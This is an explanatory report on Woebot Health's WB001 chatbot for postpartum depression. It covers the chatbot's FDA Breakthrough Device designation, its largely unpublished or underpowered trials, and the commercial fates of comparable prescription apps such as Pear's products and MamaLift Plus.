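# WB001, Woebot Health's postpartum depression program, and its FDA Breakthrough Device designation

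## What WB001 was and what the FDA designation gave it

WB001 was an eight-week smartphone program in which a chatbot named Woebot taught talking-therapy techniques to women with postpartum depression. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a Breakthrough Device designation in May 2021. Woebot Health, the developer, stopped the main trial in May 2023 after enrolling seven women, and WB001 never went on sale.

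### Postpartum depression and its treatment

As many as 75 percent of women report some symptoms of low mood or anxiety just after giving birth, according to *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026). For most of them, these "baby blues" start within two or three days and pass within two weeks. Postpartum depression (PPD) is more serious. It is a full depressive episode that begins during pregnancy or in the weeks after birth. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, sets the limit for onset at four weeks after delivery, though trials differ on the exact window. Ajayi and colleagues put the US rate at 13 to 20 percent of women after childbirth. Hackett's *Digital chatbot Woebot lands FDA breakthrough designation to tackle postpartum depression* cites a lower Cleveland Clinic figure of roughly one in ten. PPD is associated with higher rates of illness and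 death among mothers, and with cognitive, emotional and behavioral difficulties in their children.

The first choice for mild to moderate postpartum depression is one of two talking therapies. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behavior. A mother who keeps thinking that she is failing her baby would learn to check that thought against the evidence and to plan activities that lift her mood. Interpersonal psychotherapy (IPT) works on relationships, communication and major changes of role, such as becoming a parent. Doctors tend to keep antidepressants for more severe cases, and worry about the drugs passing into breast milk further limits their use.

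Many women get none of this. When it announced the designation, Woebot Health said that almost 60 percent of women with symptoms never receive a diagnosis and that fewer than 25 percent of those who screen positive get follow-up care, but it gave no source for either number. American hospitals discharge most new mothers after two days, as Hackett reported, and many then see no health professional until a six-week checkup that tends to focus on physical health. Therapists are scarce, and an appointment takes childcare, transport and money. Some women keep quiet out of shame or, as the company's chief clinical officer, Athena Robinson, pointed out, because they fear losing their parental rights. Ajayi and colleagues add that Black, Hispanic and low-income mothers face a higher risk of PPD and more trouble getting care.

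An app avoids several of these obstacles, which was the main argument for WB001. Woebot Health said in an interview on its website that about 78 percent of Woebot's conversations took place outside clinic hours.

### WB001 in use

Woebot launched in 2017 as a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, followed by a standalone app. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the venture-backed company, which called its chatbot a "relational agent", meaning one designed to form a working bond with its user. WB001 built this agent into a treatment for one diagnosis, postpartum depression.

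The fullest public accounts of the program come from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a research center at Dartmouth. One summarizes a 2023 paper on the program's design by Darcy and seven colleagues. Expert Review of Medical Devices issued a *Statement of Retraction* for a 2022 version, which it retracted and republished to correct errors. WB001 was intended for patients over 22 who had mild to moderate postpartum depression and were already under a clinician's care. It would add to that care and require a prescription.

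A patient began by choosing what she wanted to work on from a menu of twelve topics, including sleep, feeding, bonding with her baby, loneliness, frustration, "my identity" and "other stuff". She could choose as many as she liked and change them later. Woebot then engaged her three to five days a week. In the general Woebot app, a conversation took five to ten minutes and opened with a question about mood. WB001 also tracked mood.

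Woebot Health's *Pivotal Test*, the registry entry for the first WB001 trial, describes up to 30 lessons about PPD and managing mood after a birth, some of them meant to show a woman that her experience was normal. If she reported a negative mood, the app gave her access to CBT tools. In thought challenging, a user examines a distressing thought for errors. In behavioral activation, she schedules rewarding activities, because withdrawing from them tends to deepen depression. The program also included mindfulness and self-care exercises.

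The IPT tools dealt with communication, shifts in relationships and changes in a woman's sense of identity. The registry entry mentions only CBT tools, while the 2021 announcement mentions both CBT and IPT tools. Woebot Health may have added the IPT material after the first trial began, or left it out of the registry entry for brevity.

The software also kept a record of the patient's concerns, moods and earlier conversations, which the company called a clinical memory. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the program could detect when a woman kept returning to one concern or suddenly switched to another. It used these patterns to choose replies and lessons.

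The detailed descriptions of how the software handled alarming messages cover Woebot in general and a sister program, so WB001 may have differed. Woebot Health (2024) described software that scanned typed text for worrying language. When it found any, the app offered a list of emergency numbers and suicide hotlines, followed by exercises for the upsetting feelings. No one at the company read such messages in real time. In the sister program, which Ajayi and colleagues tested, an algorithm compared what users typed with a preset list of phrases, and the app reminded the user that it was not a crisis service. This approach directs a woman in danger to help but relies on her to make the call. Both WB001 trials screened out women who had a plan and an intent to harm themselves.

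### What was scripted and what was machine learning

People wrote Woebot's side of the conversation. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* describes the original 2017 chatbot as running mainly on a decision tree with suggested answers. It introduced itself to users as something close to a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

When a user typed freely, the app used machine learning to sort the text into categories, and the category determined which prewritten conversation came next. In Woebot Health's example, a user worries that her coworkers dislike her. The software classifies this as both stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and the app asks her whether that is right before continuing. Other classifiers identified mood, current activity, crisis language and off-topic replies.

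The sources disagree about whether AI generated any of WB001's replies. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary of the 2023 paper lists "AI generated conversations" alongside prewritten responses. In the company's account, *AI at Woebot Health*, Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023) wrote that large language models generated no replies in its commercial or public products, and that the company tried out generated text only in supervised studies. That statement does not strictly cover WB001, which was an investigational product. But the company announced its first trial of large language models only in 2023, as a separate study, about two years after the first WB001 trial ended. The Center's phrase is most likely a loose description of software choosing among prewritten passages.

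### Prescription software and the FDA's routes to market

A prescription digital therapeutic is software that treats a disease. The FDA regulates it as a medical device, so the developer needs marketing authorization (the agency's permission to sell it) and the patient needs a prescription. General wellness apps, which don't claim to treat a disease, can be released without FDA review.

A wellness product can differ from a regulated treatment almost entirely in what the company claims it does. Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Instructions for Use* (2024) described that app as a "general wellness or support tool". The company also had a program for new mothers. *Woebot for Maternal Health* promised mood management tools to help women feel less overwhelmed, find more social support and manage "their condition", with a notice that the FDA had not evaluated the product. Robinson had described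 WB001 in nearly the same words in the 2021 interview, but the company presented only WB001 as a treatment for PPD, and only WB001 needed the FDA's permission.

There are three main routes to that permission:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It typically requires no clinical trials, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).
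- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor.
- **Premarket approval** is the most demanding route and applies to the devices with the highest risk.

Woebot Health did not say in its announcement which pathway it planned to use. Two other treatment apps with a Breakthrough designation were reSET-O, for opioid addiction, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in 2018, and Stanza, for fibromyalgia, which went through De Novo in 2023.

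### The Breakthrough Devices Program

Congress created the program in December 2016 to speed up the development and review of certain devices. Under the U.S. Code, a device must "provide for more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating" conditions. It must also meet at least one of four further conditions:

- it represents a breakthrough technology;
- no approved or cleared alternative exists;
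- it offers significant advantages over the approved or cleared alternatives;
- its availability is in the best interest of patients.

Companies may apply at any time before they submit a device for marketing, so the evidence can be thin. According to *Breakthrough Devices Program Updated Final Guidance* (Rouabhi, 2023), a presentation for the FDA, a company has to show a "reasonable expectation" that the device could work as intended and that, if it did, it could treat the condition more effectively. Published literature or preliminary data from the laboratory, animals or patients can be enough. The presentation dates from after WB001's designation, but the 2023 revision left this standard unchanged, according to FDA Law Blog's *New Breakthrough Devices Program Guidance*.

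According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, the agency will decide on a request within 60 days. A company whose device receives the designation can ask for "sprint" discussions, which aim to settle a specific question quickly, or for talks on a data collection plan. It can also seek the FDA's agreement to a clinical trial protocol before the trial starts, and its later submissions get priority for review. For an app with few precedents, early agreement on the trial was probably more valuable than a faster review, since the choice of comparison group and outcome measure can determine whether a trial of talking therapy is convincing.

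The designation does not permit Woebot Health to sell WB001 or lower the standards for safety and effectiveness. It also does not guarantee that anyone will pay for the program. MedTech Dive reports that Medicare gives national coverage to at most five breakthrough devices a year, and Medicare mainly insures people over 65, who do not need treatment for PPD.

The designation is also fairly common. By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorized 210 of the designated devices for marketing, about 16 percent. Many of the other devices are still in development, so this isn't a final success rate. The FDA's count also excludes any device it authorized for a use other than the designated one. The number of authorizations has climbed quickly, from 81 in June 2023. WB001 received its designation in 2021, the program's busiest year. MedTech Dive counts 206 designations that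 year, compared with 145 in 2023.

### The announcement of May 26, 2021

The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorizes the device, unless the company has already made the designation public. So what the public knows about WB001's designation comes from Woebot Health, and the agency has not published its reasons for granting it. Researchers whose study was covered by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, have urged the FDA to explain why it granted breakthrough status when it authorizes a device. That change would not have revealed the reasons for WB001's designation, because the FDA never authorized WB001.

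To qualify for the designation, a device must first address a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. *Changes in Latitudes, Changes in Attitudes*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, gives stroke, cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis as examples. In its announcement, Woebot Health made the milder claim that untreated PPD poses "immediate and long-term risk to the mother and infant". Severe PPD can kill, through suicide, but WB001 was for mild to moderate cases. The trial that ended with seven participants excluded women with severe depression, according to its registry entry, Woebot Health's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*. The FDA evidently considered the disease as a whole, or what a milder case can turn into. It has also accepted depression as a qualifying condition for another device, Magnus Medical's SAINT, a magnetic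 stimulation treatment on its list of authorized breakthrough devices.

"More effective" is harder to judge. The announcement cited decades of research on CBT and IPT, and recommendations of both therapies for PPD by bodies such as the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. This is good reason to expect the techniques to help, but most of the evidence comes from treatment by human therapists. A trial is needed to find out whether the techniques remain effective when a chatbot delivers them.

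The company also pointed to a study of the bond between Woebot and its users. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* reports on people who signed up for the general app in 2019 and 2020 and answered a questionnaire within days. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, their average bond score was 3.84, close to the 4.0 seen in individual CBT and the 3.8 seen in group CBT. The study was observational, its participants were not selected for PPD, and a bond is at best a step toward recovery.

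The announcement gives no results from WB001 itself because the first trial was still under way. That trial began in November 2020 and reached its primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome, on June 14, 2021, 19 days after the announcement. The designation therefore cannot have rested on the trial's final results. Woebot Health could have shown the FDA interim data, but it did not mention any, and the reasonable-expectation standard did not require them. In the same announcement, Robinson called WB001 a "clinically-validated digital treatment". That description was premature in May 2021 and fit poorly with the company's own term for the product, "investigational".

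Woebot Health could meet the second requirement in several ways, and it never said which it used. A claim that no alternative existed would depend on what counts as an alternative, since the announcement listed antidepressants and an expensive intravenous drug among the existing treatments. It seems easier to argue that WB001 offered significant advantages over those treatments or was in patients' best interest. The company's argument about access was strongest here, since a woman could use WB001 at night, at home, without a babysitter or a waiting list. In 2023, FDA's *CDRH Issues Updated Final Guidance* confirmed that the agency may also count better access toward "more effective."

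Woebot Health also called WB001 the first digital therapeutic for PPD. When the company's interviewer asked Robinson whether this was true, Robinson answered "It is" without saying what other products the company had considered. The FDA designation does not support the claim, because being first is not a criterion for receiving it. In May 2021, the claim could only have meant that WB001 was the first in development, because it did not have permission to be sold and its first trial was still running.

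## The trials of Woebot in women after childbirth

Researchers have run four randomized trials of Woebot programs in women who had recently given birth. Only two tested WB001. One stopped after seven women, and the other finished with 83, but Woebot Health does not appear to have published its full results. Most of the available evidence comes from the other two trials, which tested two related programs and which women could join whether or not they were depressed.

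| Program | Dates | Women | Compared with | Result for depression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Woebot app (Stanford) | October 2018 to July 2019 | 192 randomized | Usual care | Small improvement on one of two scales |
| WB001, first trial | November 2020 to August 2021 | 83 | Educational app | No full results published |
| WB001, pivotal trial | November 2022 to May 2023 | 7 of 210 planned | Educational app | Too few women to tell |
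| W-PPMA | Recruited February 2023 to January 2024 | 267 analyzed | Waitlist | No significant difference |

### The general Woebot app at Stanford

Doctors at Stanford University recruited women in the first week after delivery. Half received the general Woebot app on top of usual care, and half received usual care alone, which included the six-week checkup. Everyone knew which group they were in. The trial's ClinicalTrials.gov record, Stanford University's *RCT of Automated Conversational Agent vs. Treatment as Usual*, lists two main outcomes, both measured at six weeks: the change on the PHQ-9, a general depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and the change on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), scored from 0 to 30.

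*Efficacy of an Automated Conversational Agent on Postpartum Mental Health*, a 2021 conference poster by Gunaseelan, Ramachandran and Suharwardy, gave results for the 152 women, out of 192, who completed both surveys. In the chatbot group, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 4.41 to 3.09 (p = 0.025). EPDS and anxiety scores did not differ between the groups.

The chatbot group's scores could have fallen without the chatbot, because mood often settles in the weeks after a birth, and a group that happens to score high one day tends to score closer to its usual level the next time. The control group went through the same six weeks without the chatbot, so its change is the best estimate of what would have happened anyway. Its average fell by 0.13 points, from 3.36 to 3.23, which leaves about 1.2 points of the chatbot group's fall that the chatbot might explain.

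Even this difference is hard to interpret. The chatbot group started a point higher, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups ended with almost the same score. The chatbot group also had more people in therapy at the start, 30 percent compared with 18 percent.

The poster reports p = 0.025 for the fall within the chatbot group, but a fall of 1.32 points among roughly 70 women, with the reported standard deviation of 3.40, should give a p-value of about 0.002. Comparing the two groups' changes would give about 0.03, if scores varied to a similar degree in both. The reported p-value may therefore be a mislabeled between-group result. If so, the trial did find a small advantage for the chatbot on one of its two main outcomes.

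The trial could show little about treating PPD because both groups began with average PHQ-9 scores below 5, the range for no depression. About a quarter of the women given the chatbot had not used it in the two weeks before the final survey, though 91 percent of its users were satisfied. Suharwardy, Ramachandran and colleagues later published the trial in a journal as *Feasibility and impact of a mental health chatbot on postpartum mental health* (2023). Two of the eight authors, Alison Darcy and Athena Robinson, worked at Woebot Health.

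### The first trial of WB001

The first WB001 trial was better suited to testing a treatment. It was open to women aged 18 to 45 who had given birth within the past six months and whose major depressive episode had begun in the third trimester or within four weeks of delivery. They also had to score from 14 to 23 on the clinician-rated Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), a range Woebot Health counted as mild to moderate depression. The main outcome was the HAM-D score after eight weeks.

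Woebot Health assigned the 83 participants to WB001 or to an educational app. According to the company's registry entry, the educational app was interactive and available at any hour but had no CBT or conversation. A woman given a new app may feel better simply because she expects to, or because it prompts her to think about her mood each day. When both groups have an app and neither knows which one is the treatment, these effects should be similar in both. Any difference between the groups is then more likely to come from WB001's therapy techniques and chatbot.

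The trial ended in August 2021, and no journal article seems to have reported its full results. The best evidence for this is a 2026 paper on a later trial, in which Ajayi and colleagues review earlier work on Woebot in postpartum women. They cite only two reports from the Stanford group, and Robinson, a co-author of the paper, would have known of any others.

In *Anatomy of a Woebot(R) (WB001)*, Darcy, Beaudette and colleagues (2023) cited improvements in depression (p = 0.005) and anxiety (p = 0.001) compared with treatment alone, both with a sample of 51. It is unclear which trial these figures come from. "Treatment alone" sounds like the Stanford trial, where the control group had only usual care, but that trial found no difference in anxiety. The 51 could be a subgroup of its participants, such as women with symptoms at the start, or women from the first WB001 trial, although that trial's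 control group had an educational app. The p-values also do not show how large the improvements were. These figures are weak support for WB001 until someone can trace them to a trial and a group of women.

The original 2022 version of that paper was retracted for reasons unrelated to the PPD data. According to the journal, Expert Review of Medical Devices, the authors themselves reported that the reference numbers had become muddled between drafts and that 22 unauthorized duplicate users had entered a remote trial of adolescents with depression, whose preliminary results also appeared in the paper. The authors removed the duplicates and repeated the analysis, which changed the details of one set of results but not its direction or statistical significance. The journal described the errors as honest but too extensive for an ordinary correction.

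### The pivotal trial that enrolled seven women

Woebot Health planned its next trial as the main support for an application to sell WB001. The protocol called for 210 women at up to 25 sites. Half would use WB001 and half an educational app called ED001, and all of them would continue with treatment as usual (TAU), the care they already received. The participants, the investigators and the people rating depression would not know who had which app. On ClinicalTrials.gov, Woebot Health described both apps as "a digital therapeutic for postpartum depression", probably to keep participants from guessing which one they had.

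The main outcome was the change in HAM-D6 score after eight weeks. The HAM-D6 is a six-item version of the Hamilton scale, scored from 0 to 22. Women would have one in-person visit at the start, then video or phone assessments at weeks four and eight.

The trial officially began on November 16, 2022. Boyle (2023), in *Woebot happy to enroll first patient in postpartum depression trial*, reported on February 8 that the first patient had joined "recently", so almost no one may have enrolled in the first months. Femtech Insider described the trial as actively recruiting. The trial ended on May 10, 2023, with seven women enrolled and eight sites listed.

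Woebot Health had expected much faster recruitment. It had registered a second study, *A Six-Month Prospective Follow-Up Study of WB001*, to see whether any benefit lasted after the eight weeks of treatment. That study was due to finish on June 8, 2024, so the last woman would have had to enter the main trial by about mid-October 2023 to complete eight weeks of treatment and six months of follow-up. Enrolling 210 women by then would have required about 19 a month, but the trial averaged little more than one a month.

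### How the entry rules narrowed recruitment

Woebot Health has not published an explanation of why so few women joined, but the entry rules are probably part of the reason. Participants had to have given birth within the past 92 days, and their usual care had to have been regular or stable for at least four weeks. The second rule makes scientific sense, because if a woman starts an antidepressant in the same week as the app, researchers can't tell which one helped.

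Together, though, the two rules left very little time to enroll. If a doctor first noticed a woman's depression at her six-week checkup, on day 42, and treatment started that day, she would complete four stable weeks on day 70 and have 22 days left to enter the trial. If she waited more than about three weeks for a first appointment, she could not qualify. Women who were already in care during pregnancy had more time, and "usual care" could be as little as regular follow-up visits with a clinician. But most women with PPD get no such care, as the company had pointed out.

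A woman also had to score from 8 to 12 on the HAM-D6. Her score might drop below 8 if her treatment was working during the four weeks of stable care, and a score of 13 or above counted as severe depression. Other rules excluded women with a past suicide attempt, bipolar disorder, treatment-resistant depression, or a drug or alcohol problem in the previous year.

Finally, participants had to attend the first visit in person. The eight sites were in California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Ohio, so most American women did not live near one. Travel and childcare, which are among the obstacles WB001 was supposed to remove, could therefore keep new mothers out of the trial.

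The first WB001 trial suggests that it was possible to find women with PPD to take part. Its ClinicalTrials.gov record lists a single site, the company's office in San Francisco, which suggests that most women took part remotely. The trial accepted women up to six months after birth. It must have enrolled its 83 women in roughly five months, since it collected the last data on its main outcome in June 2021. Another company later completed a trial of its PPD app, MamaLift Plus, with a sham app as the control.

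### Why the trial stopped, and what seven women can show

Woebot Health gave only "Internal company decision" as its reason for stopping the trial. It gave the same reason for withdrawing the follow-up study before anyone had enrolled. Slow recruitment is an obvious possible explanation. Money is another, since Pear Therapeutics, the best-known company selling prescription apps, had filed for bankruptcy a month earlier. Seven participants were too few to show that WB001 didn't work. The company hadn't given up on new mothers either, since it continued recruiting for another postpartum trial until January 2024.

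A short calculation shows how little seven participants can reveal. Researchers often express a treatment's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. If scores typically vary by 3 points and one group does 1.5 points better, d is 0.5. For a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect must be at least about

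d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of women in the two groups. With 105 in each, the answer is 0.39. The first WB001 trial, with 83 women, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.6. With groups of three and four, the formula gives 2.1, and a more exact calculation for such a small sample gives about 2.7.

Assuming for illustration that HAM-D6 scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, a trial of 210 women could have detected a difference of 1.2 points, while a trial of seven could have detected only a difference of about 8 points or more. The women entered with scores from 8 to 12, so to produce a difference that large, WB001 would have had to eliminate nearly all their symptoms while the control group stayed the same.

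Woebot Health posted the results on ClinicalTrials.gov on February 24, 2025, 21 months after the trial ended. The trial had too few participants to determine whether WB001 works.

### The W-PPMA trial

Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety (W-PPMA) is the program most similar to WB001 that has a full published trial. Like WB001, it lasted eight weeks and used techniques from CBT and IPT. But it offered guided self-help to new mothers in general, who needed neither a diagnosis nor a clinician overseeing their care, so the trial can't show what WB001 would have done as an addition to treatment for PPD.

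Ajayi and colleagues recruited women less than three months after birth through PowerMom, an app-based research project on maternal health. One group received W-PPMA immediately, and the other received it after eight weeks on a waitlist. Participants could earn up to $175 in gift cards for completing surveys, which attracted fraud. By looking for duplicate internet addresses and implausibly fast answers, the team found 580 fake accounts, nearly twice the number of real women who consented (296). A few of the fake accounts received gift card links, but according to the paper none was randomized.

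The enrollment target was 450 women. The paper gives two slightly different reasons for ending enrollment early. In one place, it says the sponsor closed enrollment because the trial had already met its diversity goal and the company wanted results sooner. In another, it cites "challenges in achieving the full recruitment target in a timely fashion". The registry entry, Woebot Health's *W-PPMA for Postpartum Mothers*, lists the trial as terminated with 281 women enrolled. Fourteen withdrew, 12 from the W-PPMA group and two from the waitlist, leaving 267 for analysis.

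The main depression analysis covered the 97 women who had at least mild symptoms at the start, defined as a score of 5 or more on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 with one question removed). After eight weeks, the W-PPMA group had improved by an average of 0.7 points, while the waitlist group's average had not changed. The effect was small (d = −0.16, where a negative number favors W-PPMA) and not statistically significant. In each group, nine women improved by four points or more.

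The small sample partly explains the unclear result. With 97 women, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 or larger. Even the full 450 would have included only about 160 women with symptoms, if the proportion had stayed the same, and the smallest reliably detectable effect would have been about 0.44. The trial was planned to detect an effect of 0.30. If the true effect is 0.16, a trial would need about 1,200 women with symptoms to detect it reliably.

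Other measures of mood, which included women without symptoms, gave a similar picture:

| Scale | Difference in change at eight weeks | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived stress (0 to 40) | −1.59 | −2.4 to −0.73 |
| EPDS without the suicide question (0 to 27) | −0.51 | −1.36 to 0.34 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | −0.05 | −0.91 to 0.80 |

Only the difference in stress was statistically significant. It may be real, but stress was one of several exploratory outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The women also rated their own stress and knew whether they had the app or were waiting for it. The median stress score in the W-PPMA group was 13 before and after treatment, while on the waitlist it rose from 14 to 16. The app may have protected women from rising stress, or waiting for help may have been discouraging. By week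 16, after the waitlist group had also received the app, most of the difference had disappeared.

Participants liked W-PPMA, with a median satisfaction score of 26 out of 32. The researchers encouraged daily use, but the median participant opened the app on nine of 56 days and completed one or two of its therapy tools.

Ajayi and colleagues also ran a "per-protocol" analysis to focus on women who used the app regularly. It excluded women in the W-PPMA group who had not opened the app at least weekly for half of the eight weeks, and women in either group who withdrew or did not complete the relevant surveys on time. Among those who remained, the W-PPMA group improved by 1.4 points on the PHQ-8 and the waitlist group got worse by 0.7. The effect was larger, at −0.57, but still not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.13).

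This is weaker evidence than the main result because it undoes the randomization. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but women who keep using an app for weeks may be more motivated, or have more support at home, than women who give up. The waitlist group had no app to abandon, so its less persistent members could not be excluded in the same way. The gap between the groups grew by 1.4 points in this analysis, and half of that came from the waitlist group, whose average went from no change to 0.7 points worse. More app use cannot explain that half, since those women didn't have the app.

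Ajayi and colleagues claimed "modest preliminary efficacy in reducing depressive symptoms" in an earlier version of the paper's abstract. In the published abstract, they omit that claim and call for larger trials.

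## Three other prescription apps: Pear, Blue Note and MamaLift Plus

Even if WB001's pivotal trial had gone well, Woebot Health would have needed the FDA's permission to sell the program, and then someone to pay for it. Three other companies received FDA decisions on their apps. Pear Therapeutics won authorization for three apps but went bankrupt. Blue Note Therapeutics could not convince the FDA that its app worked. Curio Digital Therapeutics won clearance for MamaLift Plus, a postpartum depression app with almost the same permitted use that Woebot Health had planned for WB001.

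### Pear: from prescription to payment

Pear tried to sell software the way a drug company sells pills. A doctor prescribed an app, the patient got access to it, and Pear sought payment from an insurer or a public program. The company launched reSET for substance use disorders in 2018, reSET-O for opioid addiction in 2019 and Somryst for insomnia in 2020, according to *Pear Therapeutics' Failure*, a Stanford business school case (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023). reSET-O was the first prescription app with a Breakthrough Device designation, according to Pear Therapeutics (2022).

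Pear reported that doctors wrote more than 11,400 prescriptions for its apps in the third quarter of 2022. Patients filled 60 percent of them, and Pear received payment for 49 percent of those filled.

| July to September 2022 | Prescriptions | Per 100 written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | 11,400 | 100 |
| Filled | about 6,800 | 60 |
| Paid for | about 3,350 | 29 |

Of every 100 prescriptions, patients did not fill 40, and Pear was not paid for another 31 that they did fill. The two losses may be connected, since some patients probably gave up when they learned that their insurance did not cover the app. But Pear supplied it to about 3,500 patients that quarter without being paid, so a lack of coverage did not always prevent treatment. The rates were improving slowly. For the second quarter, Pear Therapeutics (2022) had reported that patients filled 56 percent of prescriptions and that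 it was paid for 45 percent of those, or about 25 per 100 written.

The average price was $1,345. If insurers had paid that for every prescription filled in the third quarter, Pear would have taken in about $9.2 million, or about $15.3 million if every prescription written had been filled and paid for. Pear's costs that quarter were $30.7 million, including $17.8 million for sales and administration. At that price, it needed nearly seven times as many paid prescriptions to break even. Insurers' refusals therefore explain only part of the gap between Pear's revenue and its costs, although this calculation understates their effect because wider coverage would presumably have led doctors to prescribe more.

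Growth also fell well short of Pear's plans. MedTech Dive reported that in early 2022 the company forecast revenue of $22 million and 50,000 to 60,000 prescriptions for the year. By the time it reported second-quarter results, it had cut the forecast to $14 million to $16 million and 35,000 to 45,000 prescriptions. Actual revenue was $12.7 million. Pear had taken in $10.1 million by the end of September, so fourth-quarter revenue was only about $2.6 million, down from $4.1 million in the third quarter.

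Pear's operating loss for 2022 was $123.4 million. Its net loss was smaller, at $75.5 million, mostly because it recorded about $47 million in noncash gains on warrants and similar obligations.

### Why insurers did not pay

Insurers do not have to cover a product that the FDA has authorized. Tai and colleagues write that Pear had to approach private insurers one by one, while many of them waited to see what Medicare would do. Prescription apps also fit poorly into existing coverage categories. An insurer could treat one as a drug, a medical device or part of a clinician's services, each with different rules and different people to persuade. Most of Pear's revenue came from state Medicaid contracts for its two addiction apps. Somryst had less success with insurers, and people could buy it themselves for about $899, a high price when other phone apps are cheap or free.

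Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed the insurers in a LinkedIn post about the bankruptcy. McCann wrote that doctors readily prescribed the apps, patients used them and the apps could save insurers money, but that insurers could still refuse to pay for effective treatments. McCann also mentioned difficult market conditions.

Akili's experience supports part of this explanation. The company sold EndeavorRx, a prescription video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). According to In Vivo's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*, doctors wrote 4,558 prescriptions for it in 2022. Patients' families paid for 94 percent of them, and insurers paid for 3 percent. In June 2023, Akili launched a nonprescription version for adults.

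Others put more of the blame on Pear's business. STAT (2023) reported that the company never had a clear path to revenue and had used up more than $100 million in 2022. BioWorld's *Pear Therapeutics Inc* cited "slow uptake". That explanation fits the prescription figures better than McCann's does, since four in ten patients never used the app.

Pear's evidence for insurers was also weaker than it sounded. The company said Somryst saved an estimated $2,059 per patient, based on comparing costs in the two years after patients started the app with costs in the two years before. People often seek treatment when they are doing badly and using a lot of care, so their costs might have fallen anyway. For reSET, Pear reported that 81 percent of patients were abstinent at 12 weeks, but this figure covered 258 patients who had used the app "appropriately". As with the per-protocol analysis in the W-PPMA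 trial, leaving out people who use an app less can make it look more effective.

Pear also had a schizophrenia app. In a trial with 112 people, the drug company Novartis found no difference between it and a placebo app on any outcome. That result does not show that Pear's addiction and insomnia apps were ineffective, since they treated different conditions, but it gave insurers a reason to ask for good evidence on each product. Tai and colleagues note that insurers wanted studies that compared the apps with other care and showed a return on the money spent.

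### What was left of Pear

Pear went public in late 2021 through a $1.6 billion merger, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core*. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on April 7, 2023. It suspended new prescriptions the same day, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pear Therapeutics Files For Bankruptcy* (2023) reported, and laid off 170 people, 92 percent of its staff. Pear had about $5.2 million in two bank accounts and had a $30 million loan secured on nearly everything it owned, according to ElevenFlo's summary of a court declaration by Pear's finance chief.

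Pear's assets sold for a total of $6.05 million, according to BioWorld, with Somryst accounting for $3.9 million. Buyers got three authorized products for less than half a percent of the value of the 2021 deal. FDA authorization was evidently worth little to them without a reliable way to get paid. In May 2024 a judge said he would confirm Pear's liquidation plan, according to Law360's *Pear Therapeutics (US), Inc* (2023).

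### Blue Note: a completed trial was not enough

Blue Note Therapeutics had an app for people with cancer and, unlike Woebot Health, a full randomized trial to support it. In January 2024 the FDA found that the data did not show a benefit, and the company shut down. Pear had run into trouble after authorization, while Blue Note never got as far as asking insurers to pay for an authorized treatment. Woebot Health would have faced both the risk of failing FDA review and the risk of running into trouble after authorization.

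### How MamaLift Plus won clearance

The FDA cleared MamaLift Plus on April 22, 2024. It was the first digital therapeutic cleared for postpartum depression, according to the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression*. Innolitics' *MamaLift Plus* reproduces the agency's letter and the summary Curio prepared for its application. The app is for patients aged 22 and older with mild to moderate PPD, needs a prescription and must accompany outpatient care from a clinician. It has eight modules of text, video and exercises, normally one a week, and the clinician can follow the patient's scores on a dashboard. Its main technique is cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT aimed at changing unhelpful thoughts.

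Curio used the 510(k) route and chose Pear's Somryst as the existing device for comparison. Curio's app and Somryst both deliver CBT on a phone over about nine weeks, and the FDA classifies both as computerized behavioral therapy devices for psychiatric disorders. Unlike many 510(k) devices, these need clinical data showing that the therapy works as the software delivers it. WB001 could probably have taken the same route, since it also delivered CBT by phone and Somryst was on the market before WB001's first trial ended.

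Curio began recruiting for its main trial unusually late, in April 2023. The FDA had already received its application on November 22, 2022, according to *K223515 MamaLift Plus*. Curio stopped at 141 women instead of the planned 210 so that it could analyze the data before a deadline for responding to the FDA. The agency had most likely asked for stronger evidence during its review, which took 517 days.

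### Two trials recruiting at the same time

*Evaluating the Efficacy of MamaLift Plus Digital Therapeutic Mobile App for Postpartum* (Malladi, 2025) reports that Curio recruited its participants between April 18 and May 24, 2023. Woebot Health ended the WB001 trial on May 10, while Curio was still recruiting. Each company had planned to enroll 210 women with mild to moderate PPD and accepted only those who had given birth within about the previous three months.

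| | WB001 pivotal trial | MamaLift Plus trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women enrolled | 7 in six months | 141 in five weeks |
| First assessment | In person | Remote |
| Existing care | Regular or stable for at least four weeks | Allowed, but not tracked |
| Control group | Educational app | Sham app |
| Main outcome | Change in HAM-D6, rated by a clinician | Improvement of 4 points or more on the EPDS, rated by the patient |

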